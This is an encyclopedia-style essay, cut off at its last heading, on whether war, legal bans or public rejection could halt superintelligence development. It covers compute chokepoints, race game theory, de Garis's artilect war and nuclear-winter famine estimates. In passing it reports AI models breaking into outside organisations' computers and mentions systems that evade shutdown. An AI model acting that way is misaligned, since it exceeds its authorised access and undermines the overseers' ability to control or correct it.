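# War, prohibition and the rejection of technology as ways to stop advanced AI, and whether they could work

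## What it would mean to stop AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable general systems, and some of them openly aim to build machines that surpass people. Some scientists, politicians and campaigners want that effort to stop, temporarily or permanently. Others think nobody could stop it. A large enough war might also stop it, even if nobody intended it to.

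Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at nearly all of them. Writers define these thresholds differently. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 sets a much lower threshold for superintelligence than AI++. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most fields, or that could plan to undermine human control.

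### Halt, pause, delay and reversal

A halt means that general AI capabilities stop advancing everywhere, for years or longer. It has to be everywhere because if one country stops and another continues, the most advanced systems keep improving. A pause is a halt that is planned to end on a set date or when a condition is met. An open letter of October 2025, quoted in Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), asked for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably". Scientists might never reach that consensus, so a pause on those terms could last forever.

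On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, postponed the first and largest stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Smaller research projects at Anthropic continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but this also means that a rival who keeps training can use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

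Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence does not reduce the danger. He is right if nobody can make such a machine safe, however long they work at it. But if the extra weeks produce better safeguards, which is what Amodei says he wants them for, a delay has some value even if it doesn't stop development.

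A reversal goes further than a halt because it requires people to give up systems that already exist. That is harder to ask for, since users depend on those systems and copies may have spread. The Sanders–Casar bill comes close to requiring a reversal. According to HK01, the draft would ban both developing and owning superintelligence, and the ban would also cover systems that show warning signs such as evading shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta that broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026. Read literally, a ban on ownership might therefore cover models that companies already run.

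### Three things that could stop it

The central argument of Chalmers's 2010 paper has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones.

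This excludes progress that ends through diminishing returns. If a 10% gain in machine intelligence led to a further gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, until the gains ceased, progress would end because the capacity for further improvement had run out. Chalmers classes that as a structural obstacle rather than a defeater.

Chalmers's defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and they match the ways AI development might stop. War is a disaster. Disinclination is when the people who could build a technology reject it. Law and force are active prevention, which he imagines working through "legal, financial, and military means". Any of these could stop development before human-level AI arrives or at a later step. Today's proposals to ban superintelligence mostly target the later steps and would leave ordinary AI in use.

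Chalmers also divides defeaters into "situational" ones, which include disasters and shortages of energy or money, and "motivational" ones, which include disinclination and active prevention. Classing active prevention as motivational makes more sense if the agent is humanity as a whole, since the researchers being stopped may want to continue. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later answer to critics, describes motivational defeaters as a lack of interest or a decision not to create successors, and a society can make that decision over the objections of some of its members.

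The classification also depends on purpose. In Chalmers's terms, a state that bombs a chip factory in a war over territory has caused a disaster, but bombing the same factory to keep a rival from building superintelligence is active prevention, even though the damage is the same.

The line between refusal and law is even harder to draw. In the US elections of November 2026, communities voted on roughly 45 ballot measures about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to a Tom's Hardware count cited in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The voters' refusal looks like disinclination, but the resulting rules are active prevention because they bind companies that still want to build. If enough towns did the same, developers would run short of sites and power, which Chalmers would call a resource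 limitation. The voters were also not refusing AI as such, since Landes attributes their worries mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

Stops to AI development are perhaps most usefully sorted by whether the people able to build AI still want to. If they do, the stop lasts only as long as someone enforces it, regardless of the public feeling that produced the rule. A stop that happens because they no longer want to build AI needs no enforcement, but it ends when enough of them change their minds.

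### What frontier AI is made from

Frontier models are the most capable general models of their day. Engineers make one by setting up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and feeding it text, images and computer code. The network predicts what comes next, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This stage, called pretraining, takes the longest and costs the most. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. The finished model is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

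Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would suspend work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, as Landes describes it. A rough calculation gives a sense of that number. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The run would then need

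10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 290,000 days of work for one chip. Ten thousand H100s would finish in 29 days. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert a stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing power.

Few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all of the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. A new chip factory, or fab, costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Governments that want to control AI therefore tend to focus on chips. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei has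 backed a proposal for closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad.

Algorithms are much harder to control. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, which weakens any limit expressed in FLOP. If, for illustration, the compute required halved every year, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 10^22 after ten years, and ten H100s could train it in a month.

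There is some evidence that AI progress depends on more than chips. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies evidently think their methods are worth hiding, but a method cannot be withdrawn once it is out.

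The table shows how prohibition, war or the rejection of technology could affect each ingredient. "Unlearn" means that the knowledge or skill itself disappears.

| Ingredient | Destroy | Seize | Forbid | Unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | Yes, with force or a scrapping order | Yes, if the authorities know where they are | Yes: sales, exports, large clusters | Does not apply |
| Fabs and their machines | Yes, and rebuilding takes years | Yes, but they soon need foreign parts and expertise | Yes | Slowly, if fabs stay shut and their engineers retire |
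| Electricity | Yes, at great cost to everyone else | Yes | Yes, by refusing grid connections | Does not apply |
| Data | Hardly, with so many copies of public text | Only particular collections | Yes, though training on it is hard to see | Does not apply |
| Algorithms | Only by destroying every record and losing everyone who knows them | A spy can take them, but the owner keeps them too | Research and publication, yes; private thought, no | Only over generations |
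| Skilled people | A war could kill many | A state can detain or conscript them | Yes, it can bar them from the work | Yes, if they train no successors |
| Weights | Yes, if someone finds every copy | A copy, perhaps not the last one | Yes, including possession | Retraining can blunt a skill in one copy and leaves the others as they were |

Chips and fabs are physical objects that inspectors can count and missiles can hit. Data, algorithms and weights are information, so seizing one copy leaves the others untouched. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal, but this protects only the copies that Anthropic still controls. Stopping AI development through hardware alone would leave most of the knowledge in place, so anyone who started again would need new machines but would not have to rediscover how to use them.

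### From *Erewhon* to the calls for a ban

The idea of stopping intelligent machines is older than the computer. In *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, a traveller reaches a country that once had advanced machinery. A professor there had written a book arguing that machines would evolve until they supplanted the human race. A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" followed and, by the traveller's account, killed half the population. The victorious anti-machinists destroyed every machine that had been in use for less than 271 years and outlawed further invention. The traveller gets into trouble for carrying a watch. In Butler's plot, popular rejection, war and prohibition together reverse technological progress.

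The modern worry starts with the British statistician I. J. Good. He reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that condition.

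In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He held that even frightened governments could not prevent it, because a ban would only let a competitor develop it instead. By contrast, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged people in a 2000 magazine essay to relinquish the most dangerous lines of research.

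These remained arguments about a distant prospect until 2023. In March of that year an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months, but they kept training. The open letter of October 2025 targeted only superintelligence, and its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. By June 2026 Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* was arguing for a worldwide prohibition, and that September legislators in London and Washington introduced bills. Even the heads of OpenAI have moved somewhat towards restriction. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", The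 Business Times reports. That would cap AI at some level above human ability, far short of halting its development.

### What the systems can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. Anthropic's researchers still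 use the models mostly as assistants, not as replacements for themselves. Even so, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the company's recent speed-up to its use of AI, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. METR also looked for obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would hold back further progress over the next twelve months. It found no major one, but it changed its mind about the possible ones several times during the review and says it is not confident in the answer.

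## The argument that AI cannot be stopped

Many people who fear advanced AI also think it is pointless to try to stop it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI offers an economic and military advantage too large to forgo.
2. Many companies and states could build it.
3. Nobody can make the world forget how.
4. Anyone who abstains falls behind someone who doesn't.
5. A ban therefore changes who builds advanced AI, without preventing it.

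Vinge argued in 1993 that even frightened governments could not stop AI, because "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first". That goes too far. If every government has forbidden the work, the "someone else" must be a government that cheats or a private group working in secret. Whether either could succeed depends on how much equipment the work takes and how easily others would notice it.

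Amodei (2026) is the most prominent recent defender of the conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of 30 November, calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

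Amodei's second and third reasons are about whether a halt would be good, and both could be true even if states could easily stop the technology. Only the first is about whether a halt is feasible, and it counts against democracies stopping alone. If the halt also covered authoritarian states, it would not let them build AI first. The obstacle to such a broad halt would be the number of builders, and Amodei assumes that "a sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI.

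Amodei also thinks that rival states might agree to go slower. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026), he called in September for coordination with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese and other rivals would not speed ahead while American companies slowed down. A shared slowdown faces much of the same difficulty as a shared halt, since each side has to believe that the other is complying. But it is less restrictive, because everyone can keep selling and improving AI. Senator Sanders thinks a slowdown is not enough. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he says that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. His analogy responds to the claim that a halt is undesirable, but not to the claim that it is infeasible.

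### An advantage too large to forgo

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has spent several years arguing against the idea that AI is inevitable. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning and nuclear energy. Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to a technology. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

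Penicillin shows that a very valuable technology can go undeveloped for a decade. It is a weaker guide to AI, because wealthy companies are already building AI as fast as they can, and because some people fear that a rival's AI would leave their country defenceless, which nobody feared about antibiotics in 1930.

Grace's better argument is that a machine that would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else gives them no advantage, however capable it is. She compares building it to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because they gain nothing by it. A government that believed this would have no reason to copy a rival's project, because a second such machine would gain it nothing and wouldn't protect it from the first.

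But this works only if nearly everyone with the means to build shares the belief, and Grace acknowledges that few people are so pessimistic. In the surveys she cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%. Some governments might accept that risk if the potential gain were large enough.

Winning an AI race may also bring less of an advantage than is often assumed, for reasons collected in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect espionage to erase any lead. If they are right, a country could survive coming second. But governments might not believe this, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even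 an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

### How many could build it

The supply of advanced chips is so concentrated that very few organisations can train a frontier model today. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) therefore model the contest with only two states, citing the "immense concentration" of computing infrastructure and talent.

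It is also unclear whether both of those states are racing towards the same thing. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium, argued the opposite, citing the Chinese company Alibaba. Soon after the October 2025 letter, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. The roadmap shows that a Chinese firm has the ambition and the money, but it is not a national programme.

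More developers will probably become able to build advanced AI as algorithmic progress reduces the training compute they have to pay for. A ban that relied on there being few such developers would be easier to start now than in ten years, and would become harder to maintain over time.

### Knowledge that nobody can unlearn

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a precise form to the idea that technology cannot be held back for ever. His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines which corner fills first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills.

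Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail, because the conjecture assumes that no such case will arise.

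Bostrom's claim also sets no date, so a ban could hold for a century and then collapse without contradicting it. A world that could build superintelligence but chose not to would be consistent with it too, since Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. The claim applies only if scientific research continues, so a war destructive enough to end research would stop AI without contradicting him.

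The everyday version of the premise, that you can't put the genie back in the bottle, is right that nobody can remove the knowledge, but a method is of little use to someone who lacks the chips, and knowledge may still spread or improve more slowly. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) quotes a later paper in which Bostrom doubts that the world could deliberately un-invent a particular technology. Bostrom adds that even if every possible technology is bound to arrive, the timing and order can still matter. Reliable methods of controlling AI might come before or after the systems that need them, and even a temporary halt could change that order. Grace suspects that people tend to treat any delay that can't last for ever as no delay at all.

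### Falling behind

The claim about falling behind applies to individuals as well as to states. According to The Korea Times, Joe Benton, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, said that safety researchers feel trapped: "either they stop and other, less conscientious people take their place", or they carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm. This dilemma applies to a researcher who decides alone, whereas a rule that stopped everyone at once would stop the replacements too. So the fear of being overtaken makes voluntary restraint look foolish, but it is also the usual reason for wanting a rule that binds everybody.

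No authority can impose such a rule on states, and each government has to guess what the other will do. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restricting AI, China could propose that both slow down and expect the United States to agree. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) adds that people racing doesn't prove that racing is in their interest, just as chess champions can play each other fiercely when there is no tournament to win. In a 2023 article for Time, she instead compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but someone who sprints might break the ice.

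A simple game, made up for this reference with arbitrary numbers, illustrates when racing is worthwhile. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence or halt. If only one builds and nothing goes wrong, the builder gains W = 10 and the other loses D = 10. If both build, each is equally likely to win. In a catastrophe, each state loses L = 100, no matter who caused it, and nobody wins anything. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state builds and q if both do, and q is higher because rivals in a hurry take less care.

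| What happens | Expected payoff to a state | p = 2%, q = 5% | p = 20%, q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other halts | (1 − p)W − pL | 7.8 | −12 |
| It halts, the other builds | −(1 − p)D − pL | −11.8 | −28 |
| Both build | (1 − q)(W − D)/2 − qL | −5 | −25 |

At the lower risks, a state that expects its rival to halt gets 7.8 by building and nothing by halting. If it expects the rival to build, it loses 5 by building as well and 11.8 by halting. Building is better either way, so both states build and each loses 5, although each would have got 0 if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the world is like this, the inevitability argument is right, and a promise to halt can't be relied on unless somebody can punish the state that breaks it. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues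 that public debate mostly assumes this structure.

At the higher risks, a state that builds while its rival halts now loses 12, so each state prefers to halt as long as the other does. If the rival builds, building is still slightly better than halting, at −25 against −28. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, both halting or both building, and both states prefer the first. Grace's 2022 essay contains a similar game, with a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds, in which each player also does best by copying the other.

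The switch from one game to the other comes at the point where building alone stops paying:

(1 − p)W = pL, which gives p/(1 − p) = W/L.

Here W/L is 1/10, so p is 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers' range of 5–10% includes that threshold, but this means little because the threshold depends on the stakes. If the loss from catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 1%. The loss from being left behind, D, is not in the formula because a state that is sure its rival has halted has no need to fear falling behind.

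A state should also halt, even if its rival doesn't, when joining the race would add enough risk. Suppose a second builder raised the risk from 20% to 30%, instead of to 25%. The expected loss would then be 30 from joining and 28 from staying out. Grace reaches a similar result in a spreadsheet model where AI that nobody has made safe has only a 7% chance of causing doom. When one player puts everything into making AI more capable, the other still does best by putting everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of coming first, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival. She says that the model is probably not very good, and the result changes with its settings, but it goes against the assumption that a rival's speed is always a reason to speed up.

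### Beliefs and trust

In this game, the two governments' beliefs about the risk matter more than the risk itself. Suppose one accepts the lower figures in the table and the other the higher ones. The first builds whatever the other does. The second expects this and builds too, because −25 is better than −28, even though it expects a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. Scientific evidence that persuaded both governments of the higher risk would therefore do more to bring about a halt than evidence that persuaded only the more cautious one.

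Even two frightened governments need some trust in each other to halt. Let r be the probability that the rival halts. At the higher risks, halting has an expected payoff of −28(1 − r), and building has −12r − 25(1 − r), so halting is better if r is only above 20%. But with p = 10% and q = 15%, just past the switch, r must be above 80%, so a modest suspicion that the rival will build is enough to restart the race.

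This also makes the belief that AI can't be stopped partly self-fulfilling. A government that holds this belief sets r close to zero, so it builds advanced AI. Its rival sees this and does the same. Grace raises this concern when she objects that people use the idea of a race to justify giving up on coordination.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes a bleaker view, arguing that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe in the game (D = 100) and the higher risks still apply, halting while the rival builds brings a loss of 100, and building alongside it brings a loss of about 59. A halt is still possible, because building alone still brings a loss of 12, so neither state has a reason to break away if both halt. But it is much more fragile, because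 each state now has to be about 77% sure that the other will halt, when 20% was enough before.

Roussel and colleagues come to a similar view with a more detailed model, in a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 call for a ban. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they let one state be ahead of the other. Depending on the stakes and the size of the lead, they find four situations:

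- **Preemption:** both states race. This is most likely when they are neck and neck.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- **Harmony:** the danger is so great that both pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses out of caution, and the state behind it races to overtake.

The toy game leaves out subversion because its two states are equals. Subversion is the situation closest to Amodei's worry, with careful democracies in front and an authoritarian rival behind them. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which they think would move the world towards trust or harmony. But the letters and polls reflect the fears of scientists and the public, while the model depends on the fears of governments, which may be quite different.

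These models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As Roussel and colleagues describe that model, competitors choose how careful to be on a continuous scale, and the pressure to win leads them to skimp on safety. It has counterparts to preemption and harmony, but trust and subversion appear only once Roussel and colleagues make each state choose between racing and pausing, and allow a catastrophe to be worse than any defeat. Without the second change, catastrophe in the toy game would be no worse than defeat, a loss of 10, and a state would go on building alone until the risk passed 50%.

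Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when competitors know too much about each other's progress. A state that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. In the toy game, being surer of the rival helps because a state that learns its rival has stopped has a reason to stop as well. Ideally, inspectors for a halt could confirm that work had stopped without revealing how far it had got.

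## Cataclysmic war as an end to AI development

A war over any issue could unintentionally end AI development by destroying power stations and chip factories, which would stop most other industry too. People might also go to war over AI itself, with one side trying to build superhuman machines and the other trying to prevent it. Almost nobody proposes either kind of war as a policy, but a war could stop every developer at once without anybody's agreement, so it matters how likely that is and how long the stop would last.

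### Vinge's futures without AI

Fourteen years after declaring that governments could not stop AI, Vinge considered a future without the Singularity in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). In his scenario, AI fails before any war. Programmers never learn to exploit faster computers, enormous software projects collapse, customers stop paying for better hardware, and chipmakers stop improving it. Vinge calls this the "Age of Failed Dreams" and sketches three ways history could continue from there.

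In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back into nuclear confrontation. The title puns on MAD, or mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack because both would die. The nations use their weapons one "bad afternoon", and the survivors, reduced to Stone Age conditions, gradually die out. "The Golden Age" is the peaceful alternative, in which the population settles at around three billion and education spreads everywhere. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, and its heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost tools. Vinge thought this was the most probable of the three.

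In "MADness", one of the two violent futures, war prevents AI permanently because nobody is left to build it. In the other, the Wheel, war postpones AI until civilisation next recovers, and this may happen several times. Which of these we should expect depends on how far civilisation falls and how fast it recovers. Vinge admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles", except that the worst could probably kill everyone. He listed three works on the question, including a novel of his own, and asked for better ones.

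His assumption that the software would fail now looks wrong, but a war could interrupt successful AI just as easily. In *MADness*, Vinge (2013) ranked war between great powers as the worst threat of the coming decades, multiplying likelihood by destructiveness. He thought the world had survived the Cold War more by luck than by wisdom, partly because automated weapon systems act faster than any person can decide.

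### A war over whether to build it

Hugo de Garis, who ran an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, predicts that AI will cause a cataclysmic war. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he already expected brain-like computers to lead to the main political issue of the coming century. *The Artilect War* gives the fullest short version of his view. He thinks an "artilect", or artificial intellect, the size of an asteroid could perform 10^52 bit operations a second, compared with 10^16 for a human brain.

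As such machines come closer, he expects people to divide into Cosmists, who see building them as humanity's destiny, and Terrans, who fear that artilects would exterminate us. A third group, the Cyborgs, want to turn themselves into artilects, and the Terrans treat them as Cosmists. Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions. They have to strike early, because no human army can beat artilects once they exist. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves, and the Terran first strike starts a war that kills billions.

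Other AI researchers have mostly laughed at this. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis* records that Chris Malcolm called the scenario "entertaining science fiction horror stories". That is a put-down, not an argument, but de Garis's premises do have weaknesses:

- He gets the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50–100 million). Those are the largest wars of their time, and no war in the eight decades since has come near the curve.
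- His evidence for a bitter split is that audiences at his talks vote roughly 50/50 on whether to build artilects. People who attend such talks are hardly typical, and de Garis himself says that most of them are torn. Someone who is torn between two answers seems an unlikely recruit for a war of extermination.
- He expects the American and Chinese defence ministries to be firmly Cosmist, since neither can let the other get ahead. But then the likelier war is between those two states, and neither would be fighting to stop AI.
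- The Terrans begin by seizing a world government, which he expects to exist by mid-century. A world government that opposed artilects could simply outlaw them.

The two camps might also separate instead of fighting. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compares de Garis with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined AIs moving into space and leaving Earth alone for a time. And opponents of superintelligence in 2026 have no army or territory. They live among its supporters and work through ballot measures, open letters and bills.

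De Garis's point about timing is harder to dismiss. Anyone who believes that AI will soon be too powerful to stop has a reason to act before then, and the other side has a reason to expect it. This applies to governments as much as to ideological camps, though a government would probably start with a few targeted strikes, which kill far fewer people unless they escalate. Even a full artilect war might not stop AI. The Cosmists would build it if they won, and victorious Terrans would have to keep enforcing a ban for as long as anyone knew how to build AI.

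### What a nuclear war would do to chipmaking

A nuclear war could close a chip factory without hitting it. A power cut can ruin the silicon wafers inside, and the plant needs a constant supply of gases, chemicals and spare parts. TSMC's factories also depend on foreign partners for software support and updates, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. Electricity would be hard to restore, since the largest transformers are custom-built and often take more than a year to deliver even in peacetime. Funding for frontier AI would disappear too, because companies and investors provide it in the hope of future profits, and survivors would spend what they had on food and shelter.

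A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed research on the wider effects of nuclear war in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review warns that supply chains, financial systems and communication networks are so entangled that a local shock could spread through all of them. It sets out four scenarios for others to model, with 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and one warhead. All four take place in the Northern Hemisphere, where TSMC, ASML and the three main makers of AI memory are also based.

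The worst damage to chipmaking might come from hunger. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where no rain washes it out. It would block sunlight for years. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, published the most detailed estimate of the resulting famine. The team took six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and ran each through a climate model. They fed the results into models of four staple crops and of ocean fisheries, then worked out how many calories each country would have left. They assumed that international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. Three of the six cases show the range:

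| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last figure is about 80% of the study's 6.7 billion people, a total based on 2010 population data. In that scenario, calories from crops fall by around 90% three to four years after the war, and most countries can feed less than a quarter of their people. The bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are not hit, so their chip fabs and toolmaking plants might survive even if the engineers who run them starved.

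### How far to trust the famine estimates

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the food trade stops. Xia's team found that everyone could eat even with 47 million tonnes of soot if countries shared food equally, wasted none of it and gave people all the crops that now feed animals. A world at war is very unlikely to manage that, but the finding means that much of the predicted death toll depends on how people behave. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* similarly concludes that an effective response could avert famine in all but the most severe catastrophes.

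The largest war in the table may also be too large. It uses 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as the biggest of the National Academies' scenarios. The National Academies committee assumed that each side would hold back about half of its stockpile.

Researchers disagree most about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, modelled an India–Pakistan war of 100 small weapons at Los Alamos. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for weather to remove it, so the cooling would be slight, brief and mostly around the Arctic. They estimated that about 0.2 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere, compared with 5 million in the older estimate for the same war. If the same 25-fold gap held for the largest war, its 150 million tonnes would fall to 6 million, close to the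 mildest case in the table.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how each group models the fires and the soot they release. Critics of the Los Alamos work say it left out the moisture in the rising smoke, which releases heat as it condenses and carries soot much higher. Another study of regional war, described by ZME Science, found that fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires would have little or no effect.

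Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at the nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories have an interest in playing down an effect that would make a nuclear first strike suicidal, though he accepts that some of their criticism is fair. The National Academies committee left the dispute unresolved. It ran no models of its own, had no mandate to assess radioactive fallout, and concluded that the uncertainties compound from one step to the next, so nobody can precisely predict the outcomes of any particular war. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

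Soot might also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) predicts a sharp rise in ultraviolet light, with extra deaths from skin cancer for a century. That would make outdoor work dangerous while survivors were rebuilding farms and power lines. The paper comes from the same Rutgers group, so it isn't independent support for the soot estimates.

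### What would survive

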